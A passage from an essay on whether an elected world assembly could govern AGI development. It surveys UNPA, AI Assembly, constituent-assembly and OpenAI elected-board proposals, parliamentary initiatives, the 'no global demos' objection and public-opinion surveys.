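Admitting every country would cover the whole world, but nearly three-quarters of the members would come from countries where voters cannot freely remove their rulers. The UNPA Campaign proposes some protection by requiring that members come from the national parliament, including any opposition, and that governments not appoint them. Secret ballots and seating by political group would make it harder for a government to punish a member for a vote, and the assembly could bar governments from recalling members early.

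These rules would help opposition members from countries that tolerate some opposition, but would do little for China, whose legislature has no opposition members. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, offers a precedent for checking delegations, but it looks only at whether a delegation fairly reflects the political groups in its national parliament. If that parliament contained only government loyalists, a delegation of loyalists would pass. PACE also expects national rules to respect pluralistic democracy, which a body open to all UN members could not demand. Another drawback of secret ballots is that a Kenyan voter, for example, could not find out whether her own member had voted to pause a training run.

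**Admitting only freely elected delegates** would make the assembly more credible but exclude most of the people it was meant to serve. Only about 1.9 billion of the 7.9 billion people outside the United States live in democracies, so fewer than one in four non-Americans would have a delegate. The rule would also greatly increase the influence of the United States, the country whose decisions outsiders want to affect. The American share of the seats would rise from 4% to about 16%, and in the seven-country assembly, which would lose India and China, it would rise from under 10% to 46%.

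Someone would also have to decide which elections were free. Schwartzberg proposed a professional commission that could set standards of fairness, call off voting in countries that failed to meet them, and require a minimum turnout, perhaps only 20% at first. Its rulings would be bitterly disputed. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and Mexico, so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have misclassified them. The commission would also have to judge American elections. V-Dem no longer rates the United States as a liberal democracy, although Nord and colleagues find that its elections have so far held up.

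The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly favours admitting all countries now and moving to direct elections later, as part of its plan for the assembly to grow gradually. This would represent everyone from the start and give reformers in undemocratic countries something to campaign for. A ruler might also allow a freer election for an advisory body in New York than for his own office. But direct elections may not be free, and although the campaign wants all members to be directly elected, it sets no deadline and no penalty for states that refuse.

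Recent history gives little reason to expect governments to democratise on their own. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. They find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, but only 5% of the world's people live in countries that are now democratising. Faced with a firm deadline, China's government would probably leave the assembly rather than allow free elections, and the assembly would then have the same gaps in coverage as if it had admitted only elected members.

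One compromise would let every delegation speak and question witnesses but give votes only to members who had won a free election. People in autocracies would still have some representation, though poor, and their delegates could not outvote elected ones. But China would have little reason to accept second-class membership. India's government, which V-Dem rates as autocratic, would have even less, since it can point to the hundreds of millions of people who voted in its last election.

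## Proposals for an elected assembly over AI

A UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) would have to divide its time among every subject the UN deals with, but some people have proposed an assembly specifically for AI. Democracy Without Borders, the group that launched the UNPA campaign, wants an AI Assembly to supervise inspectors under a new UN treaty. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist based in Rome, wanted a few states to convene a constituent assembly, a body that writes the founding rules of a new organisation. In 2016, Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning a governance board elected by people around the world.

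| Proposal | Who would choose the members | Which AI decisions they would reach | Whether their votes would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assembly | Not stated; probably national parliaments | How a UN authority inspects civilian and military AI | Not stated; probably not |
| Constituent assembly | At first, the states that join | The terms of an AI treaty, and a shared public laboratory | Yes, on states that accept the treaty |
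| OpenAI's governance board | Voters in much of the world | OpenAI's own, though Altman didn't say which | Not stated |

### An assembly to watch the inspectors

Democracy Without Borders bases its case on dangers that no country can manage alone. AI in nuclear warning systems could act on a faulty radar signal, armies could deploy autonomous weapons, and people might lose control of a system much more intelligent than they are. The group wants a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to a later protocol, as governments did on climate change. A world conference of governments, companies and campaign groups would open negotiations. The new system would have a panel of scientific and policy advisers, an AI Global Authority to carry out inspections, including military ones, and the AI Assembly to oversee the whole system.

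This assembly would be closer to the important decisions than a UNPA, because the Global Authority's inspectors could examine the companies' work. If the inspectors did not object to a training run with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, a Kenyan member could publicly ask the head of the authority why it had accepted that risk, and could propose a lower limit.

A national parliament oversees a nuclear regulator in much the same way, but it can also change the regulator's legal duties or cut its budget. Democracy Without Borders doesn't give the AI Assembly either power. It describes the assembly's job as "oversight, scrutiny and democratic input", which suggests its votes would be advisory. It also doesn't explain how members would get their seats. It calls the assembly parliamentary and wants a UNPA to take over the assembly's work eventually, so national parliaments would probably send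 delegates at first. The AI Assembly would then have the same problem as a UNPA with countries that don't hold free elections.

A clause in the convention would provide for the handover to a UNPA. This arrangement is sensible because campaigners would not have to win a separate General Assembly vote before anyone could oversee AI, and a working AI Assembly would be a useful precedent for a broader one. However, the diplomats negotiating the convention would need the United States and China to accept inspections of their military AI, which is about the hardest thing to ask of either country. The inspections could work without an assembly, so the diplomats might well drop the assembly to get a deal.

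The group hoped the world conference would take place in 2023. The UN has since set up its Scientific Panel, which does some of the work intended for the advisers. But the UN has no convention on AI and no inspectors for an AI Assembly to oversee.

### Guerreschi's constituent assembly

Guerreschi's plan for AI grew out of an earlier one for global decisions in general, which a congress of the World Federalist Movement approved in 2007. Guerreschi (2007), in *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, suggested starting in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto:

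1. Perhaps 30 states with a fifth of the world's people form a caucus, which pays for long public discussions about how to elect a constituent assembly.
2. When 30% of UN members (58 countries) have joined, the caucus lobbies the others for a resolution under Article 22 of the UN Charter to create the assembly.
3. When the caucus has half of the UN's members and half of the world's population, it passes the resolution itself.
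4. Citizens vote in referendums on the election rules. States whose citizens approve them must then accept the treaty that the assembly writes, and face heavy economic penalties if they leave within ten years.

The third step has the same limits as the Article 22 route to a UNPA. Half of the members might not be enough to pass the resolution, and the resolution could not give the assembly power to make law. The binding force would come from the referendums and from the other members' threat of sanctions.

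Guerreschi's plan would, unusually, let undemocratic states join if they promised their citizens free speech, private communications and a secret ballot when taking part in the global process. China could in theory accept that more easily than free national elections. But the promise would be very hard to enforce. A Chinese voter could not easily criticise her government's AI policy in a global campaign and then go back to avoiding the subject.

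Guerreschi launched the AI version, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, in March 2023, and it needed far fewer founders. In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, he recalls that two American states convened the Annapolis meeting that led to the US Constitution. He wanted to begin with seven countries, which would agree on the assembly's first rules with the AI companies that joined early. The assembly would then draft a binding treaty and design a new international organisation. Votes would at first be weighted by population and GDP, partly because three billion people cannot read or have no internet access.

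To persuade countries to join, the plan offered them a share in a public-private AI laboratory that would cost at least $15 billion and have its own supply chain. A country without advanced AI gains little by signing a treaty that only restricts other people's laboratories, but a share in a laboratory would give its government a reason to join before the United States and China did. The members could later bargain with those two countries from a stronger position.

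The laboratory could also make the danger worse. To give anyone a reason to join the plan, the laboratory would have to build advanced models, so the plan would add a developer before it restrained existing ones. Companies that joined early would help write the rules for their own industry. A budget of $15 billion might not keep the laboratory at the frontier for long, because American companies are increasing their investment so quickly.

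By mid-2024 Guerreschi reported meetings with several interested states, especially African ones, formal interest from a regional organisation with over 30 members, and discussions with three of the five leading AI companies. He named no state that had joined. That July, his *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* introduced a coalition of campaign groups to continue the work, which he hoped states would join later. The coalition is named after the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. One of his appeals on the funding website Manifund, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised nothing.

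In late 2025 Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI told its donors that it had moved from seeking the support of many states to persuading a few people who influence Trump. Its 356-page *Strategic Memo* profiles more than a dozen of them, including Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk, Pope Leo XIV and Altman, and suggests how to approach each one. Guerreschi and his colleagues now want the United States and China to lead a global treaty. They consider Trump the obstacle, because Xi Jinping has called for global AI governance since 2023.

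They met more than 85 people on an American tour in October 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 they claimed to have working channels to four of the 12 people they most wanted to reach. They had also begun private consultations in Washington on what a treaty might contain. The organisation has one full-time employee and spends about $7,500 a month. In its latest appeal it sought $30,000 to last another 90 days.

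The change is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe soon, since Trump can start negotiations with China and a caucus of 30 small states can't. But the elected assembly does not appear in the coalition's recent accounts of its work. In 2024 Guerreschi criticised treaty plans led by the United States for leaving out China and many other countries. His present plan includes China, but Kenyans would have no more say in it than in the earlier American plans. They might be safer under the treaty, and for many people that would be enough.

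### Altman's elected board

Sam Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a board. OpenAI could have created the board itself, without a treaty or another government's consent. Altman said that if he weren't involved in AI, he would wonder why the people who were got to decide what happened to him. Louise Liebeskind adds in *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* (The New Atlantis) that he was reading James Madison's notes on the US Constitutional Convention for guidance.

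Altman didn't explain who would vote, or whether the board could overrule the company's managers. If it could, non-Americans would have had a binding vote on whether to train or release a model, which is more than Democracy Without Borders proposes. But the board would have controlled only OpenAI. If it had delayed a model, customers could have gone to a competitor, and non-Americans would have faced the risks of the competitor's models instead.

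In a 2023 interview with ABC, Altman instead imagined major governments and trusted international institutions sending representatives to write a "governing document" that companies like OpenAI would follow. It would set out what AI systems should do, should not do and should never touch. Such a document could cover the whole industry, but governments would choose its writers, so ordinary people would have no more voice than they have in the UN's existing forums. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that society as a whole should create an "alignment data set" to give AI human values.

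Liebeskind doubts that any such gathering could work. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, who installed his first successful steam engine in 1712, inviting Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a representative sample of peasants to decide how people should use it. They could not have foreseen the industrial revolution, and she thinks democratic deliberation is bad at governing new technologies because people cannot deliberate well about problems they haven't yet seen. This is a good objection to asking an assembly for a complete plan, but a weaker one to asking it whether a particular training run is too dangerous. The peasants would have had no forecasts of what steam power would do, whereas a world assembly would have expert estimates of the risk, even if the experts disagreed.

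OpenAI never created the elected board, but the experience of its actual board in November 2023 suggests how an elected one might have fared. The directors dismissed Altman but failed to persuade the executives and employees that he should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on the reporter Keach Hagey's book. He soon returned. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a commentary in Scientific American, concludes that venture capitalists and a giant technology company now controlled OpenAI, whatever its legal structure. Directors elected by millions of voters would have been harder to ignore, but they would still have needed the staff to stay.

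On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced a new safety committee, whose members then included Altman. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the announcement with the 2016 quotation and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world" it mentioned.

### The expert panel on AGI

A 2025 report on AGI for the UN General Assembly gives elections no role. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, made up of the assembly's former presidents, commissioned it from a panel of experts. dw2's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) likens the Council to Britain's House of Lords, where former politicians often show better judgement than they did in office.

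Jerome Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, a research group on the future, chaired the panel. Its other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, whose fund also gave Guerreschi's coalition its first funding, according to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (2026). The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* notes that they served in their personal capacities, so they did not speak for their governments.

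The panel wants the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, lists what the session should agree on:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn member states of dangers;
- an international system to certify that AGI systems are secure, remain under human control and do not deceive people;
- a UN framework convention on AGI;
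- a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

Glenn describes none of these bodies as elected. The observatory would report to governments, and governments would negotiate the convention. The certifiers would mainly need technical skill, because a vote cannot settle whether a model is deceiving its testers. But how much risk a certified system may still carry is not a technical question. Assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lot could consider it, although their answers would only be advice. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* cites the Global Citizens' Assembly on climate and Taiwan's citizen forums on AI as early examples of such deliberation.

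The panel submitted its report to the president of the General Assembly in May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A year later, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, was still asking member states to request the special session. He also quoted Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, as saying that the Scientific Panel had no working group on AGI and that its members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and human rights. Bengio said that ordinary academics, as well as members with links to industry, resisted discussing the more hypothetical dangers.

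Many voters in poorer countries might care more about jobs and access to AI than about a small chance of extinction, and some would probably vote for faster development. An elected world assembly might share these priorities, so a campaigner who wants one mainly to stop dangerous training runs could be disappointed.

### What parliamentarians already do together

Glenn suggests, among other things, that the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) set up a committee with AGI experts to draft model laws. Each parliament could adopt these to license the development and use of AGI in its own country. The IPU has not yet set up such a committee, but its members have worked a good deal on AI.

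In November 2025 more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Kuala Lumpur. In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), they rejected "the concentration of power in the hands of a few actors" and called for the Global South to have an equal voice. They also wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on red lines for AI. Most of their 13 recommendations concerned work within their own parliaments, such as training members, creating committees to scrutinise AI, and setting rules for AI-generated imitations of politicians. They asked every parliament to report its progress by June 2026.

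The IPU's committee on democracy and human rights took this up in Istanbul in April 2026. In the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), it counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken significant action on AI. It asked member parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, exchange experience, press parliamentary views in UN negotiations, and give their own members independent expertise. The IPU has no power to enforce these requests.

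The request about expertise responds to a real weakness. IPU (2026) reports that parliamentarians at the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026 said many legislatures, especially in the Global South, needed better technical advice and research support. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, which helped to organise the sessions, reported in *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) that many parliaments cannot get the expertise to assess AI's risks. A committee without its own advisers has to rely largely on what AI companies tell it.

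The IPU has also organised a webinar about the most serious dangers of AI. Its *Extreme risks from AI* describes these as AI that can carry out major cyberattacks, help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. The IPU argues that elected representatives must help set the limit on risk because that limit depends on what a society is willing to accept. This is also the best argument for a world assembly, but the IPU uses it to support work by national parliaments.

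The listed speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who co-sponsors a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. She can vote on a law that would bind OpenAI. A Romanian or Costa Rican speaking alongside her can try to persuade her, but this is influence rather than an institutional voice, because she has no duty to answer. The IPU's members include 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments, but not the US Congress.

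The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians from the Council's 46 member states, has gone further on AGI itself. On 24 June 2026 it adopted Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, which asks member and observer states to consider red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing "super AI", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The United States is an observer state, so the request applies to the country where most of the leading companies are. The resolution also asks European governments to remove barriers to innovation, build their own AI and tolerate more risk, which makes it hard to tell how much its supporters want a moratorium.

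PACE also wants all states to consider creating a multilateral body solely to oversee AI. The body could set common standards, draw up a regulatory framework and coordinate the work of existing organisations, with all interested groups taking part. PACE did not ask for the body to be elected or supervised by a parliamentary assembly, even though PACE is itself an international assembly and has endorsed a UNPA.

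PACE gives people in its member countries a vote, through their parliamentarians, but its decisions are only advisory. It cannot order a government to adopt a moratorium, summon an American chief executive or inspect a data centre, and neither can the IPU or the Kuala Lumpur conference. Anything compulsory would have to come from the members' own parliaments, which can pass laws and question their own ministers.

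Those national powers could be effective if enough parliaments adopted the same licensing law, as Glenn proposes, and no country would have to wait for a world assembly or American consent. Parliaments would still have to decide whether to license a product or the company that makes it. A product licence, like the sales ban that a treaty assembly might impose, would not stop a dangerous training run in Texas. If Kenya refused to license any company that carried out such runs anywhere, the company would have to choose between the run and the Kenyan market, but that choice would be difficult only if many countries did the same.

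## The objection that there is no global people

Laws work partly because people who voted against them usually obey them anyway. A world assembly that could stop a training run would need the same obedience from countries that had lost the vote. Critics argue that it would not get this obedience and would have no right to it, because the world has no demos, no single people able to govern itself. The argument has four premises:

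1. Majority rule is legitimate only within a demos.
2. A demos needs mutual trust, shared public debate and a willingness to lose votes.
3. The world's people lack these things.
4. They cannot acquire them in time, which here means before companies and governments have made the main decisions about AGI.

Together these claims imply that no world assembly should have binding power over AGI. They do not count against weaker kinds of voice, because nobody has to obey an assembly that only questions companies and passes recommendations.

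### From the Maastricht judgment to Kymlicka

The best-known version of the argument comes from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 1992 twelve governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union and set out a path to a common currency. A German citizen complained to the court that the treaty would take so much power from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that his right to elect it would mean little. In October 1993 the court found the treaty compatible with the German constitution but set limits on further integration.

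The judges held that democracy depends on conditions that a law alone cannot create. Social groups must be able to argue freely and continuously, so that a public opinion forms and shapes what the state does. Voters must be able to see and understand how the authorities reach decisions, and to communicate with those authorities in their own language. The judges thought Europe might develop these conditions over time, with the help of parties, associations, newspapers and broadcasters. For the time being, national parliaments had to supply most of the EU's legitimacy, and the Bundestag had to keep important tasks. The CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, publishes the German text of the judgment.

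Dieter Grimm, a judge of the same court who did not sit on the case, developed the point about language in a 1995 essay. He argued that democracy needs more than elections every few years. Between elections, parties, associations and the press must carry people's views to those in power, in a language their audience understands. Because few Europeans could follow a political debate in a foreign language, he concluded that giving the European Parliament more power would not make Europe much more democratic. Peters et al., in *National and transnational public spheres*, place Grimm among several prominent authors who found that Europe lacked a common identity and a shared space for public communication. Kraus (2005) describes how, as a result, people who know little about what the EU does come to mistrust it.

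David Miller bases his version of the objection on trust. He argues that people will accept a decision that goes against them if they believe the other side is arguing in good faith and would accept defeat in its turn. In his view, a shared national identity is the main source of that belief among people who will never meet. He also thinks a demos has to be fairly stable, since someone who gives way today needs to expect the same people to give way to her later.

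The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in reply to Held that democratic politics is "politics in the vernacular". Many people speak a second language well enough for work or travel but miss the idioms and allusions that political argument relies on, so an educated elite tends to dominate debates held in several languages. Kymlicka would rather people influenced world affairs through their own governments. Kenyans, for example, would debate at home what their government should demand over AI, then hold it to account for what it did at the UN.

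### Who decides who the people are

In *The State "über alles"* (1995), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler illustrates the Court's view of the demos, which he rejects. He imagines that Germany absorbs Denmark and tells the Danes not to worry, since they will have full representation in the Bundestag. The Danes would still be horrified. On the Court's view, this is both because Germans could always outvote them and because majority rule is legitimate only when Danes rule Danes. By population, the Danes of the 1990s would have held about 6% of the Bundestag's seats. Americans would hold about 4% of the seats in a world assembly allocated the same way, so an American could reasonably see herself in the Danes' place.

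Part of the Danes' grievance is that nobody asked them before absorbing their country. The Court accepted that a majority may bind a people that has agreed to join. When the Bundestag approves a treaty, it also legitimises the later majority decisions that the treaty allows, including those on which Germany is outvoted. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, no democracy could join an organisation that did not decide everything unanimously. They required the treaty to define the organisation's powers clearly enough for the Bundestag to foresee what it was approving, and the majority to respect each member state's constitutional principles and "elementary interests". Germany could also end its membership.

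Weiler thinks the Court contradicted itself, because on its own theory a parliament without a demos should have hardly more authority than an emperor. But consent seems enough to justify limited majority rule among peoples who do not form one demos. If Congress ratified a treaty that let an assembly halt training runs above a stated level of risk, Americans could not complain that strangers had simply taken them over. The Court's conditions would cause more trouble, since any government that wanted to continue a run could claim that its elementary interests required it.

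Another weakness in the first premise, familiar from the argument over borders, is that no people can settle by vote who belongs to it. In October 1995, 50.6% of voters in Quebec chose to stay in Canada. Other Canadians had no vote, although secession would have broken up their country. A few days earlier, the Cree of northern Quebec had held their own referendum, in which about 96% voted to stay. Quebecers, Canadians and the Cree could each claim to be the people entitled to decide, and the result of a vote to choose between them would have depended on who took part. Goodin's puzzle about who counts as affected by a decision has the same form.

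*On the Demos and Its Kin* (Abizadeh 2012) argues that theorists cannot solve this puzzle by looking for a people that existed before politics. Suppose a government is legitimate because it expresses the will of its people. A vote cannot settle who those people are, so theorists define them by a shared culture. But governments shape culture through schools and official languages, so cultural boundaries depend on politics too. That leaves only common descent, and the theory ends up defining the people by ethnicity, which most of its supporters would reject.

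This is convincing against anyone who thinks of a demos as a natural fact, but a critic of world democracy need not think so. The borders of the United States came from wars, purchases and treaties, yet most Americans accept a federal election that goes against them. The critic can say that democracy depends on whether people trust each other now, however they came to do so. The argument then depends on evidence about when losing voters accept the result, not on a theory of peoples.

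The first premise also makes the present arrangement harder to defend. If a majority has authority only over its own demos, an American majority has no authority to expose Kenyans to the risk of a lethal training run. The critic might appeal to the all-subjected principle and reply that exposing people to a risk is different from ruling them, but that does little to justify the risk to the people exposed. The premise therefore seems to leave nobody with the authority to create a danger that crosses every border.

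### Democracies with many languages

India and Switzerland show that a democracy can do without a common language. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, and at the country's first general election in 1951–52, fewer than one Indian in five could read. In 1977 Indira Gandhi, who had jailed many of her opponents, lost an election and left office. V-Dem researchers now class India as an autocracy, but it had held competitive elections for decades before they did so. Switzerland has recognised German, French and Italian as national languages since 1848, and its citizens vote in national referendums several times a year.

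Switzerland is compatible with Kymlicka's argument because its language groups mostly live in different areas, and read newspapers and follow politics in their own languages. The Swiss therefore seem to hold several vernacular debates before one national vote. This is encouraging for a world assembly, whose voters would also have to debate separately before their representatives met. Machine translation might help those representatives, and voters could use it to read opinions from abroad, but it would not give voters in Kenya and Canada a reason to read the same newspapers.

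Miller replies that the Swiss have a national identity as well as their separate languages. They think of themselves as Swiss, with a common history and institutions they value. The same reply applies to India, whose independence movement brought together people from many language groups. These countries show that the Court put too much weight on language, but not that a democracy can work among people who have no sense of belonging together.

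Weiler and Habermas think that political institutions can create this sense of belonging. Weiler points out that Germany and Italy became states before most of their people fully thought of themselves as Germans or Italians, and that states have often made nations by imposing a language or favouring one version of history. He also wants to separate citizenship from nationality, so that people could belong to a wider political body because they share its values and accept its duties, while remaining Danes or Germans in their culture. Habermas argued against Grimm in 1995 that European democracy does not need a people that exists before politics (Hwang, *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?*). He developed the point in a 2001 lecture, arguing that solidarity among citizens of a nation had itself formed slowly and that this process need not stop at national borders (Arndt 2001, *Habermas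 and the Preservation of European Modernity*).

Miller objects that political principles cannot replace nationality. People in many countries believe in free speech and equal rights, so these beliefs do not explain why a Dane belongs with other Danes and not with Swedes. They also give her no shared past to feel loyal to. The point about belonging doesn't apply to a world assembly, which would have no outsiders and so no border to justify. The point about a shared past does apply, and it is more serious. Belief in human rights might lead an American to vote for a world assembly, but she would need a stronger attachment to obey it when it told her country to give up something Americans thought vital.

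The history of nation-building is also a difficult precedent, because states made nations through compulsory schooling, military service and official languages, often against the wishes of minorities. A world assembly would have none of these means, and few cosmopolitans would want it to. Its public hearings and elections could teach people more about each other's problems, but they would have much less influence than a national school system.

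*Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) examines the conditions that sceptics consider necessary for democracy. One clear case of a democracy without a condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary. India in the 1950s was poor, unequal, mostly illiterate and divided by language and religion, but it held free elections. It is therefore hard to argue that the world must become rich or culturally uniform before it can govern anything democratically. However, each exception lacked only some of the usual conditions, while the world as a whole lacks nearly all of them, including a state that can enforce the result of a vote. Even if global democracy is possible, which is all the argument establishes, it may still be very unlikely.

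### Surveys on a world parliament

Researchers have asked many people whether they would like more democratic global institutions. A fair amount of the evidence goes against the third premise, at least if respondents answered sincerely.

Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera ran an experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States on how people want the UN to be designed. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* explains the method, which market researchers first used to find out which features of a product buyers care about. Each respondent chose between versions of the UN that differed in features such as who appoints delegates, how countries share the votes, whether anyone has a veto, and how binding decisions are. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered by comparing how often people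 chose versions with and without it.

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022) reports that people widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over member states. They also favoured giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. However, their preferences depended partly on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. A demos in the critics' sense needs people who accept a fair rule even when it reduces their influence.

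Ghassim and Markus Pauli later studied support for a world government. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, majorities in every country surveyed except the United States supported a democratic world government that would deal only with global issues.

| Country | Support for a democratic world government on global issues |
|---|---|
| Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia | 77–82% |
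| Hungary | 75% |
| Turkey | 73% |
| Spain | 70% |
| France | 67% |
| United Kingdom | 64% |
| Russia | 58% |
| Argentina | 56% |
| United States | 45% |

The United States also had by far the largest share of strong opponents, at 24%, so support is weakest in the country whose companies the assembly would most need to restrain. The wording of the question matters a good deal too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government* reports that 53% of Australians rejected a world government when the question did not specify what kind, but a majority accepted a democratic, limited one.

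A survey in 2021 and 2022 asked 2,000 people in each of 20 countries about an elected world assembly. According to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research agency, the assembly in the question would be democratic and draft treaties against climate change, and every adult in the world would have one vote to elect its members. *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2023) reports strong support for the global policies in this survey. However, the published shares leave out people who had no opinion, which makes support look broader than it is.

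The way neutral answers are counted can make a large difference to measured support for a world parliament. Democracy Without Borders commissioned a poll in 101 countries that asked whether people supported a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". According to the UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026), 40% were in favour, 27% were against and 33% were neutral. Leaving out the neutral answers would raise support to 60%.

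Fabre and his co-authors also checked whether people sincerely supported a worldwide limit on carbon emissions that would pay everyone an equal share of the proceeds. They surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. One check was a list experiment, in which people say how many policies on a list they support but not which ones. A second group gets the same list with one policy added, and the difference between the groups' averages shows support for that policy without anyone having to admit to it. The researchers found no sign that people were giving the answer that sounded good, and majorities were willing to sign a petition with real stakes. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) adds that three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the plan even though they understood what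 it would cost them. Because the tests concerned this plan, they do not show that people were equally sincere about a world assembly.

In 2021, Ghassim tested whether support for international bodies collapses when governments attack them, using survey experiments on more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Australia, France, Indonesia, Kenya and Turkey. Criticism by governments and protests by citizens reduced support for the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization only to a limited extent, and the bodies could generally neutralise the criticism by defending or reforming themselves. The ten countries did not include the United States or China.

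Even the best of these surveys measures approval of an institution, which doesn't show that people would accept being outvoted in it. People who support a world parliament may imagine that it will agree with them. They may also consider themselves members of a world community without wanting to defer to it. The International Environment Forum's *Wide support for effective global governance* reports that most respondents in one survey called themselves global citizens, although this was more common in the rich G7 countries than in the BRICS group, which includes China and India. A more informative experiment would tell respondents that a world assembly had voted narrowly against their own government on a matter of security, and ask whether their government should obey.

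### How long trust takes to grow

The Court thought that Europe's missing conditions might develop within the EU's own institutions. Others are more pessimistic. In Weiler's summary of their view, a new people could emerge, but on a "geological" time scale.

Swiss history suggests something in between. In 1847 Protestant and liberal cantons defeated a group of Catholic ones in a civil war that lasted less than a month. The victors wrote a federal constitution the next year, and the Catholics accepted it, but no Catholic conservative joined the federal government until 1891. From 1874 the losing side could force referendums on federal laws, so it could sometimes win. The institutions came first and trust followed, as Weiler and Habermas would expect, but trust took more than forty years to develop, even among neighbours who had been allies for centuries.

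If AGI arrives within ten years, nothing similar will have happened across the whole world by then. The fourth premise therefore seems right about the trust a world parliament would need to set taxes or allocate welfare spending. Carrying out a single agreement on dangerous training runs may require much less trust, so the premise may be wrong about that case.

### A vote of 55 to 45

Imagine that the United States and China have ratified a treaty that lets a world assembly stop training runs. An American company plans a run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. The American government thinks the run is vital to the country's safety, because a Chinese company is a few months behind and the new model would help defend American power stations and hospitals against attack. The assembly votes 55% to 45% to halt it.

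In an assembly of 700 members, that is 385 votes to 315. The United States would have 15 seats under the compromise between states and population, so at least 300 of the losing votes came from other countries. The vote therefore did not simply set foreigners against Americans, although only Americans have to give something up.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that parties that lose an election accept the result out of self-interest, if they expect to do better over time by staying in the system than by fighting it. Americans would have to believe several things to make that judgement about the halt.

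| What the losers must believe | What could give them a reason to believe it |
|---|---|
| The vote was honest | Free elections of members and a public count |
| China will stop its own runs too | Inspections of data centres |
| They could win a later vote | The same rules for every country, and changing alliances |
| They will be safe if the majority is wrong | A time limit on the halt and help with defence |
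| The majority took their safety seriously | Trust in people abroad |

Only the last of these clearly needs a demos. Good rules and reliable inspections could mostly be enough for the others, at least in principle. A Texan whose side loses a vote in Congress may think Californians are foolish, but she usually assumes they don't want foreign hackers to shut down her hospital. She has much less reason to assume that about voters in Russia, whose delegates may be following orders from a hostile government.

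Yet a demos might not be enough to secure obedience either. In 1860 Americans shared a language, a constitution and a revolution, but when Abraham Lincoln won the presidency, seven Southern states seceded before he took office because they thought he threatened slavery. Shared nationality may not keep losers obedient when they believe they are losing something they cannot do without. Much of the obedience in ordinary democracies also comes from courts and police, and a world assembly would have neither.

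Countries sometimes obey outside rulings that go against their interests, even when they don't share a demos with the other party. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that the disputed Bakassi peninsula, where Nigeria had stationed troops, belonged to Cameroon. Nigeria objected but withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008, after the UN had helped the two presidents negotiate the terms. But the United States rejected the same court's 1986 ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. A great power that ignored a ruling about a small neighbour seems unlikely to obey one that it thought endangered its own survival.

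One response is to require a two-thirds majority for a halt. The assembly would then need 467 votes, so the 385 cast for a halt would fall short and the run would go ahead. Americans would be happier, but the people whom the 385 members represent would face a risk that their representatives had voted to refuse. They too would be losers who think their lives are at stake, and they would have to trust the American company. Changing the threshold changes who has to trust others, but it doesn't remove the need for trust.

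### Whether a common danger creates a people

Held replied to the critics that people in different countries already live in "overlapping communities of fate", because decisions in one place increasingly shape lives in another. An AGI training run that could kill everyone is about the clearest possible example, because if it went wrong, an American engineer and a Kenyan farmer would both die.

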